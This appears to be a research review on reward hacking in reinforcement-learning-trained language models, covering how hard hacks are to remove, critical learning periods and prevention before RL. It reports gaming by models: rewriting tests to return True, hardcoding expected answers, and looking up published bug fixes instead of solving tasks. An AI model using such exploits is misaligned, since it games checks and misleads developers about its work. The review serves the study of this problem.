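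A countermeasure can also weaken over time because the hack has corrupted the standard it relies on. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests an agent in a small simulated world. The agent forecasts how learning from a new experience would change its behaviour, and rejects the experience if its current reward estimates rate the changed behaviour as worse. A variant that compared the agent before and after each single update did not reliably prevent hacking. The agent's behaviour changes only after its critic, which estimates future reward, has begun to rate the new behaviour more highly. By then, the estimates used to judge the update already rate the hack higher. A fixed formula such as Xu's does not have this weakness, but a monitor that a team keeps retraining on rollouts from a contaminated run might.

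### Hacks and other bad habits that training removed quickly

An experiment in *MONA* (2025) is evidence against the idea that removal is slow. MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") trains an agent to seek only the immediate reward of each action plus an overseer's approval of it, so that a multi-step scheme is not reinforced for its eventual payoff. The experimenters started with an agent that always hacked in a small simulated environment called Camera Dropbox, then trained it with MONA. The agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent learning from scratch.

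The experimenters wanted to know whether MONA works by changing the agent's incentives or by steering its exploration away from hacks. An agent that already hacks can benefit only from changed incentives. The design also comes close to testing timing, because it applies the same countermeasure from different starting points. Starting with an agent that already hacked caused no extra delay. The main reason to doubt that this result carries over to language models is that the environment is small. An agent with a handful of possible moves will soon stumble on honest behaviour again, whereas a language model that has stopped attempting real solutions to hard programming problems may take much longer to produce one that works.

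Supervised fine-tuning avoids that difficulty because the developer supplies the honest answers. Epifano (*Correct, Don't Delete*, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful examples begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After 857 training steps on bad medical advice mixed with ordinary chat, 28.5% of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's coherent answers to a standard set of open questions were misaligned. Another 107 steps on corrected answers reduced this to 2.4%. The same number of steps on unrelated chat instead reduced it to 14.9%, so a good part of the repair came from benign training of any kind.

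The early countermeasures in the same study were less effective than the later repair. When Epifano corrected a quarter of the bad advice before training, the misaligned share was 19.5%, and with half corrected it was 14.1%. These early versions left the rest of the bad advice in the data, while the later repair contained none, so the comparison does not show that repair beats prevention. The study does show that a learned tendency can mostly disappear from the usual tests after an eighth as much training as it took to instil. It provides less evidence about reward hacking, because Epifano edited the data for a second model, trained on demonstrations of hacking, only before training and did not try to repair that model afterwards.

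*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an RL method, Dynalize, that looks for new hacks in the model's outputs during training and adds a penalty for each kind it finds. It can therefore act only on hacks that have already begun. In counselling and creative writing tasks, it allowed longer training and produced better responses than the reward model alone. This suggests that a penalty can still work against hacks that a developer notices while they are spreading, at least on one kind of task, though the experiment didn't measure how much an earlier penalty would have helped.

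### What removal costs

A correction may stop the hacking and still leave a worse model. Xu measured both accuracy on the test questions and the visual-hacking score in runs that applied a penalty from the first step, at one of three strengths. The last column below is the difference between the previous two.

| λ | Visual-hacking score | Accuracy | Correct, unchanged by shuffling | Correct, changed by shuffling |
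|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Xu interprets the lost accuracy as inflation, meaning correct guesses the model made without using the video. The last column partly supports this, because the share of correct answers that depend on frame order rose from 4% to 17% as the penalty grew. But the model lost three times as many correct answers that don't depend on frame order as it gained of those that do.

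The reward may have caused some of the loss. If the training normalises advantages as standard GRPO does, it enlarges the small gap between the rewards for a hack (0) and a wrong answer (0.1). In a group of 15 penalised hacks and one wrong answer, the wrong answer has an advantage of about +3.9, so the update makes errors more likely. The model could also raise its reward by learning to recognise shuffled videos and answer them differently, which would lower the visual-hacking score without the model understanding the original videos any better. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that the model is watching the video after a penalty than before one.

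None of this shows that removing a hack late harms performance more than preventing it. The accuracy figures come from runs that had the penalty throughout, and Xu gives none for the three runs that differ in timing. After late correction, Epifano's model scored 10.5 points below the original model's 85.5 out of 100 on held-out medical questions. But that gap reflects both the bad training and an incomplete repair, and a longer repair might have closed it.

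How hard a hack is to remove may depend on what the developer set up beforehand. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a method for channeling what a model learns from hacking into a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer deletes after training. With the adapter deleted and the loophole closed, the models solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the original model, about the same as with the best other countermeasures in the study. Removal then takes one step, but only because a monitor sorted rollouts during training, so the effort is closer to that of prevention than to that of waiting until the end.

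### Whether the earlier training leaves a trace

If a learned hack could not be removed, a corrected model would differ permanently from one that never went wrong. In physics, a system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its past as well as its present conditions, as when iron stays magnetic after a magnet is taken away. Xu uses the word only "by analogy", for the run that formed the shortcut quickly and lost it slowly. Demonstrating hysteresis would require raising the penalty, lowering it again, and checking whether the model behaves differently at the same setting on the way up than on the way down. Xu leaves this to future work.

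Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, ran a test closer to that design, on preference training instead of reward hacking. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. A number called β affects how strongly the preferences act. Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure. (In the original derivation of DPO, a larger β instead holds the model closer to its starting point, but the test only needs the two settings to differ.) The experiment took copies of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to β = 0.01 by two routes:

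- Path A trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01.
- Path B trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then for 200 steps at β = 0.01.

If only the final setting mattered, the two paths would give similar models. Pollanen compared them on small sets of test items, measuring how much more probable the model found the right answer than the wrong one. A positive number means that it favoured the right answer. The averages over five random seeds were:

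| Ability | Path A | Path B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Keeping to a format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Path B did worse on all three, and Pollanen concludes that exposure to a high β does damage that lowering it does not undo. The statistics are weak, however. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if the paths were equivalent. With three abilities tested, a common correction would require a p-value below 0.017 for each, and none is that low. For logic, Pollanen also reports a test that uses only the ranks of the differences, which gives 0.0625. That is the smallest value possible with five seeds, so the test could not have reached the usual 0.05 level however consistent the results were. The scores also come from few items, three for logic and two for resisting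 false claims.

Path B also trained for twice as many steps, so some of the damage may come from the extra training rather than the higher β. A third group trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01 would separate the two explanations. Even if the higher β caused the damage, 200 steps of milder training without recovery show that the damage is slow to repair, but not that it is irreversible. The experiment also measures lost ability, whereas a hack is a gained behavior, so the result is better evidence that the order of preference training can matter than that hacks are permanent.

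The strongest sign that correction doesn't fully erase a learned hack comes from Beigi and colleagues. They took a coding model that had learned to exploit flawed tests and trained it on the true reward for 80 steps, which reduced its hacking rate to 0.03. When they restored the flawed tests, the model was hacking in a quarter of rollouts within 22 steps. The original model had taken 164 steps to reach that rate, about 7.5 times as long.

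They asked the model about the tests' weaknesses at each checkpoint, and its answers suggest that it could still find exploits after training on the true reward had taught it not to use them. Its score for reasoning about exploits was 0.71 after that training, compared with 0.78 for a model that had continued to train on the flawed tests. Closing all three known kinds of exploit left the score at 0.73. Only random rewards, which carry no information about the task, returned it to its starting level.

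The 7.5-fold speed-up may come from better programming rather than memory of the hack. By the time the flawed tests returned, the model had practiced programming much more than the original had, and a better programmer might find the same exploits sooner. Isolating the effect of past hacking requires a comparison with a model that trained for equally long on the true reward before first encountering the flawed tests. Deng and colleagues' finding that a model's starting rate of hacking does not determine its time to onset is another reason to make that comparison before attributing the speed-up to memory. Whatever the cause, a developer who corrects such a model and then runs RL again with the same loophole open has far less time to notice the hack than in the first run.

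## What path dependence and critical learning periods show

Researchers working with image classifiers and simulated robots have found cases in which later training could not undo the harm from a brief early disturbance. Xu's "critical window" for penalties is a similar claim. But most of the evidence comes from small networks that started from random weights, whereas a language model enters RL with most of its abilities already in place.

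### Why the order of training matters at all

Suppose a developer trains a model for one small step on data source A and then for one step on source B. Each step moves the weights θ against the gradient *g*, the direction in which the error rises fastest, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η. The step on A changes the weights by −η*g*_A. This also changes the gradient for B, by about −η*H*_B *g*_A, where the matrix *H*_B describes how B's gradient varies as the weights move. If B comes first, the corresponding change is −η*H*_A *g*_B. Adding up both steps in each order gives the formula that Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, takes as a starting point:

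$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B)$$

The effect of data order shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so for small steps order matters much less than content. Still, given two models trained on the same two sources in opposite orders, Sweeney could tell which was which in 92% of cases across four language models, though the difference between them faded with further training.

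In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found a similar trace after much longer training. They taught Llama-3.2-1B facts about people with invented names in six successive batches. A simple classifier reading the model's activations could then tell names in the first batch from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more epochs (passes through the data) on all six batches mixed together, its accuracy fell to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Later training therefore weakened the record of the original order without erasing it. That record may not affect the model's behavior, even though a classifier can detect it.

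In RL, order also matters because the model produces its own training data. An early update changes which rollouts the model samples next, and those rollouts determine the next update. A hack that appears at step 20 therefore affects all later data. The formula for two fixed sources leaves out this effect.

### The blurred-image experiment

The idea of a critical period comes from biology. Kittens that cannot use one eye during a certain phase of early life never develop normal vision in that eye, even after it is opened. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in artificial networks. Their network was tiny by today's standards, but most later work on the subject starts from their experiment.

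The researchers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. For the first epochs they blurred each picture, much as a cataract would, by shrinking it from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarging it again. They then trained on sharp pictures for 160 more epochs, however long the blur had lasted. If they removed the blur within the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network largely recovered. If they removed it later, the final error was up to three times as high as without any blur.

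They also varied when a 40-epoch period of blur began. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and little or none when it began after accuracy had levelled off. The same pattern appeared in other kinds of network, with another training algorithm, and with a constant learning rate. The last result rules out the simplest explanation, that the learning rate had become too small for the network to recover. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the main experiment with a standard ResNet-18 and found the same pattern, with accuracy about one percentage point lower.

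Some disturbances did no lasting harm. When Achille and colleagues turned the pictures upside down or shuffled the category labels, the network quickly returned to normal accuracy after the disturbance ended. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less harm than blurring them, because the network learned nothing about pictures from the noise but learned from the blur that pictures have no fine detail.

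### What the damage depends on

Achille and colleagues explained the pattern with Fisher information, which measures how much a network's predictions change when its weights change slightly. They tracked its total over all the weights:

$$\mathrm{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y|x)}\left[\lVert \nabla_w \log p_w(y|x) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here *p*_w(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the network with weights *w* gives to label *y* for picture *x*. The formula takes the gradient of the logarithm of that probability, squares its length, and averages the result over the pictures and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. A high value means the network's output depends heavily on its exact weights.

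In normal training the total rose steeply and then fell, even while accuracy was still improving slowly. Blur did the most harm in the epochs when the total was high. A network trained on sharp pictures relied mainly on its middle layers. After 100 epochs of blur it relied more on its upper layers, and the middle ones stayed underdeveloped even after the blur was gone. If the blur ended earlier, the network could partly reorganise. Achille and colleagues concluded that a network builds its strong connections early and then loses the ability to redistribute them. This fits their measurements, but the main evidence is that the total and the harm from blur rise and fall together, which does not prove that one causes the other.

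Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, looked for the cause in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. A deep linear network has many layers, but each only multiplies its input by a matrix, so it has none of the complications that might produce critical periods by accident. Theirs had two parallel pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs add up. For a single feature of the data, the last layer of pathway *a* learns according to

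$$\tau\,\frac{dp_a}{dt} = q_a^{\,D-1}\,(S - K_a - K_b)$$

where *p*_a is the strength of the pathway's last layer, *q*_a the strength of its earlier layers, *D* the number of layers and τ a constant that sets the speed. *S* is the strength the feature should have, and *K*_a and *K*_b are what the two pathways already contribute. A pathway that is already strong learns faster, and this advantage grows with depth. Once the two contributions add up to *S*, learning stops in both pathways, even if one of them has learned nothing.

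In a four-layer network with two pathways, blocking pathway B for the first 150 epochs caused pathway A to learn every feature. Blocking B from epoch 750 to 900 made almost no difference, and a block in the middle of training affected only the features that the network had not yet learned. So the harm depended on what the network had yet to learn when the block began, and how long it had trained mattered only indirectly.

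In another simulation, the experimenters blocked B early and also made A permanently unable to represent one feature. Once they unblocked B, it learned that feature and no others. B could still learn, but it had no error to learn from on the other features.

GRPO similarly makes no update when every rollout in a group hacks. Closing the loophole is like disabling the feature in pathway A, because the hack stops earning reward and the remaining error can drive learning again. If this analogy holds, a contaminated model should be able to recover once hacks earn less reward than honest work, as long as it still produces some honest solutions.

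The same study also trained linear networks to fill in the missing entries of one matrix and then another. Training on the first matrix harmed performance on the second when fragile features learned from the first also fit the second's known entries well enough, and the harm was greater in deeper networks. This suggests that correcting a reward hack is riskiest when the hack can still partly satisfy the new tests. If memorised answers sometimes pass the stricter tests, for example, training puts less pressure on the model to stop relying on them.

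### Countermeasures that work mainly early

Weight decay (a training rule that keeps weights small) and data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the data) both help a classifier handle pictures it has not seen. *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) tested when in training they are needed. In runs of 200 epochs, a network with weight decay throughout had a test error of about 5%. Switching it on after epoch 50 raised the error to 7%, but switching it off after about epoch 100 did not raise it. Applying it for just the first 50 epochs worked almost as well as applying it throughout. The timing of data augmentation mattered much less.

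The right checkpoint for a restart therefore depends on the countermeasure. A countermeasure that behaves like weight decay has to be in place before the model settles into a way of solving the task, so the developer has to restart from a checkpoint before that point, while one that behaves like augmentation can be added later. These experiments don't show which of the two a penalty on hacking resembles.

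The finding that weight decay can be dropped halfway through training does not carry over to reward hacking. After Golatkar and colleagues switched it off, nothing in the training data rewarded the network for becoming worse. In RL with an open loophole, hacking is still rewarded after a monitor or penalty is removed, so the model can discover the hack at any later step.

Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, proposed a way to find the end of a critical period while training is under way. After each epoch, they measure how far the network's weights have turned from their random starting values:

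$$d_i = 1 - \frac{\theta^0 \cdot \theta^i}{\lVert\theta^0\rVert\,\lVert\theta^i\rVert}$$

The distance *d*_i is 0 if the weights after epoch *i* still point in the same direction as the initial weights θ⁰, and it usually rises fast at first and then more slowly. The method fits a straight line to the last five epochs of this curve, with both axes scaled to their maximum values, and treats the critical period as over when the line's angle reaches 45 degrees. Training then continues without extra copies of the data or on only part of it. This cut training time by up to 60% with a negligible loss of accuracy.

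The method is designed to save computing, and it finds the point after which extra data stops helping. A developer choosing where to restart instead needs the last checkpoint from before the hack began to spread, and can look for it directly by measuring how often each saved checkpoint hacks. The 45-degree rule also comes from image classifiers that began with random weights. A language model begins RL from trained weights and may move only a short distance from them, so there is no reason to expect the rule to apply.

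### Early experience in reinforcement learning

The closest parallel to reward hacking in this older literature comes from RL itself. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) shows that agents that store their past experiences and train on them repeatedly can learn too much from the first ones and then fail to benefit from later ones. In an extreme test, an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points, trained on those alone for 100,000 updates, and then resumed normal training. It had still not recovered after almost a million new data points.

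The cause was the network, not the data. Another agent had performed badly because it made nine updates per step instead of the usual one. When they gave its stored experience to a fresh copy with random weights, the copy learned quickly. Their fix was to periodically reset the last few layers of the network to random values and keep the stored experience. (For the smallest networks, they reset every layer.) On 26 Atari games, resets raised a standard average score from 0.380 to 0.478. On simulated robots, one algorithm's score rose from 501 to 656. Performance recovered quickly after each reset, and on tasks without the problem the resets made no lasting difference.

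The success of resets supports restarting, and a developer who restarts can discard the weights but keep the data. Nikishin and colleagues found that emptying the store of experience at each reset badly hurt performance, so the saved data was important for quick recovery. The rollouts of a contaminated run are mostly hacks and not worth imitating, but they are useful for training a monitor. Wong and colleagues trained their probe on such rollouts.

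The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to language models. In the runs discussed here, GRPO trains on fresh rollouts at each step, so the model does not go over its first hundred rollouts thousands of times. Its early experience matters instead because it changes what the model tries next. Resetting layers to random values would destroy much of a language model's ability to write, so returning to an earlier checkpoint is the more practical equivalent.

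### Whether a second attempt ends in the same place

A restart only helps if the second run can end somewhere different from the first. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, studied when the outcome of a run becomes fixed. They trained an image classifier for *k* steps, made two copies, and finished training each with the data in a different random order. Then they mixed the two finished sets of weights, *W*₁ and *W*₂, in different proportions and measured the error of each mixture. The barrier between them is

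$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \mathcal{E}\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2\big) \;-\; \frac{\mathcal{E}(W_1) + \mathcal{E}(W_2)}{2}$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the error. A barrier close to zero (they allowed up to 2%) means that the two copies ended in the same region, since every mixture works about as well as the originals. When the copies separated at the very start, mixtures in all but the smallest network did no better than guessing. But the outcome became fixed early. The smaller networks reached that point after 3% or 1.5% of training, and ResNet-50, a larger one, after 20%. Giving the later copies as much training as the earlier ones did not change the result.

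This suggests that restarting from a mid-training checkpoint with only a new random seed will tend to give a similar solution, so the reward, the data or the countermeasure has to change as well. The point applies even more to a language model, since every checkpoint of its RL run comes from the same pretrained weights. The K2 Team merged the weights of five separately trained copies into one model, which suggests that the copies had stayed in a common region of weight space.

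Runs that end in the same region can still behave differently. Frankle and colleagues measured errors on a fixed set of labelled images, whereas in RL, chance determines when a model first finds a hack. Deng and colleagues found that hacking onset came at very different times in repeated runs of the same recipe. A developer who restarts from the same checkpoint and changes nothing else may therefore avoid the hack, but only by luck.

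### Checkpoints that match and then diverge

Developers usually test a checkpoint's behavior to decide whether it is ready for the next stage. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested whether two checkpoints that behave alike also respond alike to further training. This is the most relevant recent experiment for deciding whether to keep a corrected model, although it studied refusals of harmful requests rather than reward hacking.

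They began with a 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2-1B, partway through its pretraining, after about 49 billion tokens. From this checkpoint they made six branches and trained each on 500 million more tokens, about 1% of what the model had already seen. The branches differed only in this last stretch of text:

- ordinary web pages
- web pages chosen with a different filter
- writing about values and how AI models should behave
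- safety material, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of them
- mathematics
- synthetic educational text

Every branch then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught it to refuse harmful requests, followed by the same further training. Lu and colleagues measured how much refusal each branch lost in that last stage, which they call erosion. For a set of test prompts, it is

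$$E = R_{\text{SFT}} - R_{\text{final}}$$

where *R* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, after fine-tuning and after the last stage. Using the loss instead of the final rate separates a branch that keeps its refusals from one that simply started with more of them.

After fine-tuning, the branches were nearly the same. The web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%, and they differed by about a point on tests of ability and instruction-following. The further training then made them diverge. Each row below gives the drop in refusal rate in percentage points, averaged over three test sets and three random seeds.

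| Further training | Web branch | Safety branch |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on preferences scored by an AI | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO on votes by human users | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| GRPO on finding greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| GRPO on an arithmetic game | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| DPO on a different model, Pythia-1B | 25.3 | 10.5 |

None of this training was meant to change refusals. In the GRPO runs, the reward depended only on a correct numerical answer. Both branches learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy on divisors, so the safety branch did not keep its refusals by learning less. In one DPO run, the weights of both branches also moved by the same amount.

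In the other branches, the content and position of the last stretch both mattered. The second kind of web text and the mathematics gave no protection, the writing about values gave no consistent protection, and the synthetic educational text helped on some tests. Refusal fell by about 36 points when the model trained on the safety material and then on web text, but by about 21 points in the opposite order. So the safety material worked better when it came last, at least in these small models.

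These models had little ability to lose. After fine-tuning, the safety branch scored 24.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, which is about what guessing gives. A match on such tests is weak evidence that two capable models would also match. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests in the main experiment and scored 0.9 points lower on ability tests, so what it kept was partly a general tendency to refuse. On Pythia, the safety branch started 4.7 points below the other branch, which makes the two harder to compare.

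The most important limit on this result is that the effect shrinks as the added text becomes a smaller share of pretraining. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment from later checkpoints with the same 500 million tokens. When those tokens equaled about 1% of what the model had already seen, the safety branch kept 9.1 points more refusal than the web branch. At 0.1%, it kept 3.0 points more, which is within the variation between seeds, and at about 0.01%, after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, it kept only 0.5 points more. Commercial models are in or beyond that last range, so a short stretch of text at the end of their pretraining may have no lasting effect. But RL data influences a model differently, because every update pushes the weights towards whatever earned reward, so the number of tokens is a poor measure of how strong its effect can be.

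Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, found that earlier rewards can also change how fast a model learns later. He trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B on a game in which the model picks A or B twice. One copy earned a reward with 90% probability for one sequence of answers and 10% for any other. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both then learned a new version of the game. In all eight pairs, the copy whose rewards had depended on its answers improved faster, by 4.0 points on average over the test. In a second experiment, both copies trained on the same prewritten answers and got the same number of rewards. The copy whose rewards depended on the answers again learned a new task faster, by 8.7 points.

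The scores before the new task did not reveal this difference in learning speed. On two of the four possible test sequences, the faster learners started with lower scores than their twins. Schulz therefore warns that evaluation scores can mislead a team estimating how much training a correction will need, and recommends a short trial run instead.

However, the copies in the first experiment differed in how fast they learned, and after 16 updates both had reached the same performance. The closest thing in the experiment to unlearning was a test on the reverse of the rule they had been rewarded for. In a replication with eight new starting checkpoints, the advantage on that test was only 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. All copies had also practised the reversed sequence in another game, which may have hidden an effect. These experiments used toy games and small models, and they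 do not show whether a history of hacking makes a model harder or easier to correct.

### How far the analogy holds

In the critical-period experiments, the blurred-image network had failed to acquire an ability and had to build features it had never formed. A model that hacks has instead acquired an unwanted ability, which correction has to make it lose or stop using. A coding model that learned to replace run_tests(), for example, already knows how to program, so correction mainly has to change which of its abilities it uses.

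The experiment with shuffled labels is a closer match to correcting a hack late in training. The network had to replace a wrong connection between pictures and labels with the right one, and it did so quickly and completely. If hacks behave like wrong labels, late correction should work. But the classifier received the right label at every step, so the result supports correction by fine-tuning on honest solutions more than correction by further RL.

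The analogy is also weaker because RL starts from a pretrained model, which has already formed its basic features. The first steps of RL therefore have no obvious counterpart to the early phase in which a classifier forms them. Hacking can also begin late. A late period of blur hardly affected a classifier that had already learned fine detail, but a model can still discover a loophole in its last hundred steps of RL, and a more capable model may be more likely to. These differences are reason to reject both the claim that developers only need to guard an opening phase and the claim that only a restart can help after hacking begins.

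The analogy applies better to a second kind of harm from hacking. While hacks earn full reward, the model gets little practice at solving hard problems, so it may not learn skills that honest training would have taught it. In Beigi and colleagues' runs, the share of solutions that passed the full tests fell sharply as hacking spread. The model may have lost the skill, stopped using it, or never developed it further. A developer could find out by giving a corrected model as many honest training steps as a model that never hacked, then comparing how many problems each solves. If the corrected model stayed behind however long the correction lasted, that would be a critical period in the strict sense.

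Two inferences hold despite these differences. First, a countermeasure is likely to work faster while the model still makes many honest attempts, as both the linear networks and GRPO's arithmetic suggest. This favours acting early, but the timing depends on how often the model still tries honest solutions, which a developer can measure, and not on a fixed period of training. Second, models with equal scores can behave differently under further training. Lu and colleagues showed this for refusals, and the quick relapse that Beigi and colleagues reported suggests it for hacks. A corrected checkpoint and one from before onset may both hack in 3% of rollouts and still differ in how soon they would reach onset. To compare them, a developer can briefly train both with the loophole reopened and record how many steps each takes to reach onset.

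## Acting before reinforcement learning begins

Before RL begins, no hack has earned any reward, so the developer has nothing to undo. They can change the data used to train the model before RL and the tasks used during RL. The clearest evidence that this earlier data matters comes from the fine-tuning demonstrations of Khalifa and colleagues.

### What about 190 hacked demonstrations did

In their arithmetic game, a model can hack by changing either the problem or the test, and the true reward is exact and takes almost no compute to calculate. The experimenters first trained eight open models with RL alone. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, and the other six got better at the game. They then fine-tuned the models that had not learned to hack on the o4-mini demonstrations, of which about 190 (1.2%) were hacks, and repeated the RL.

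This time Qwen2.5-7B began hacking within 100 steps. In the final evaluation it hacked in 96% of attempts when it always chose the most probable next token, and in 85% when it sampled with ordinary randomness. Qwen3-8B peaked at 80 to 90% during training. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, hardly hacked, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in the models' earlier training explain the resistance, but they did not test this.

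All of these models had a hacking rate near zero when RL began, so Qwen2.5-7B would have passed a check at the end of fine-tuning.

The demonstrations also seem to have taught a particular way to hack. Almost every hack by the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test to return True. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack from RL alone, never changed the test and instead changed the target to a number it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B also hacked more outside the arithmetic game. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, 3% of its solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks before any of this training, and 38% were after it. After training, the model wrote the expected answers into its code, which the arithmetic game had not taught it to do.

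### How much contamination it takes

A second experiment varied the share of hacked demonstrations while keeping the fine-tuning set at 2,000. The table gives the approximate hacking rates three small models reached in the RL that followed.

| Model | 5% hacked | 10% or 20% hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45 to 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45 to 52% |

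Hacking also began later in the 5% runs for all three models. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share affected only how fast hacking developed, since every run ended at about the same hacking rate.

The number of hacked demonstrations alone does not explain these results. Llama-3.2-3B hacked in under 20% of attempts with about 190 hacked demonstrations among 15,599, but in 80% with 100 among 2,000. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that small models respond to the concentration of hacks. However, the smaller set also had far fewer honest demonstrations, so the model may have started RL less able to solve the problems, and a hack spreads more easily when honest solutions are scarce.

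Honest demonstrations may make a model less likely to hack. Qwen2.5-3B hacked in about 60% of attempts after RL alone, but in only 19% after fine-tuning on a set that was 95% honest. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from a final evaluation and the second from the training curve.

### Removing the hacks once

Khalifa and colleagues deleted every hacked demonstration, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the rest and ran the same RL with the loophole still open. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78. This was the best result of any countermeasure they tried, including penalties during RL.

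The filter applies the true reward only once to each demonstration, whereas a countermeasure during RL has to check every rollout throughout training. This makes filtering attractive when a correct check, such as a long hidden test suite or a human reviewer, is too slow or expensive to use as the reward.

Two things limit the result. The first is that the arithmetic game allows a perfect filter, and most tasks don't. A filter that caught 90% of the hacks would have left about 19 in the data, or 0.12%. The lowest contamination in these experiments was ten times that, and nobody has shown whether 19 hacks would be enough to restart the process.

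The second is that Qwen2.5-7B did not hack under RL alone, so cleaning its data returned it to a state that was already safe. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, however, learned to hack with no demonstrations. Filtering cannot remove a hack that a model finds for itself, so the developer of such a model also has to work on the tasks.

### Finding the exploits first

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, did this at a much larger scale. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two models, with 310 billion and 1.02 trillion parameters, that Xiaomi trained mostly on multi-step coding tasks. In early experiments, the models tended to hack. When asked to fix bugs in open-source projects, they repeatedly looked up the published fix instead of working it out. For example, a model asked to fix a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool, installed a newer release of pytest and read the solution there. Its code then passed the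 tests.

The team made three changes before the final run. The first was to the data for mid-training, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They used hacks from the early experiments to write examples in which the model reflects on its faulty reasoning, revises that step and continues with actions that respect the task. The examples keep the original mistake recognisable and make the correction explicit. The team found that this improved the model's alignment but gave no figures.

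They then cleaned the environments by deleting build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that could reveal a solution, along with everything in each project's version history after the commit that the model had to repair. They also cut off network access to published fixes and told the model not to look for existing solutions. To check whether the tests rewarded the right thing, they had a coding agent attempt each task four times and a second agent judge the attempts against the task's description. If the tests had passed a solution that the second agent thought wrong, the team reviewed the task.

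Finally, the team used a "hack agent" to attack the cleaned environments. It started from the known exploits and found many others that the team had never seen in training. After each round of repairs, the agent tried again and usually found more. The team stopped when the agent could no longer exploit any environment.

Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts for both models throughout the final run. This is encouraging, because even the smaller model is more than twenty times the size of the open models behind most of the evidence so far. But each step used about 25,000 rollouts, so a share just under 2% would still be nearly 500 hacks per step. The low rate also can't be attributed to the preparation alone, because a grader was removing the reward from confirmed hacks during the run, and the team did not train a comparison model without the preparation.

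The figure also counts only the hacks that the grader recognised, so it would omit any exploit that both the hack agent and the grader missed. If a hack agent finds nothing, any remaining exploits are beyond that agent's ability, but the model in training keeps improving and may surpass it. The team expected this and kept auditing rollouts for new exploits throughout the run.

The early experiments supplied the hacks for both the mid-training examples and the hack agent's starting list. A developer without such runs would have to guess which hacks to look for.

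### Documents that describe reward hacking

A developer might also try to change the model's attitude to hacking, so that it passes up exploits nobody has found yet. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Anthropic, 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether training a model on documents about hacking changes how much it hacks. They generated two sets of documents, neither of which contained an example of a hack. One set described a fictional world in which Claude, Anthropic's model, pursues reward and often hacks, and the other a world in which Claude never does. They trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a mediocre phone.

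In the largest model of the main series, the hacking rate rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the documents about a hacking Claude and fell to 3.5% after the documents about an honest one. With the same documents, the rate in Claude Haiku's base model rose from 4.1% to 7.2% and fell to 2.9%. The pattern held in most but not all of the models. The increase from the documents about hacking was larger than the decrease from the documents against it, though the two sets differed in size as well as content. As a side effect, the documents against hacking increased the share of the largest model's answers that reasoned about reward from 0.5% to 2.2%.

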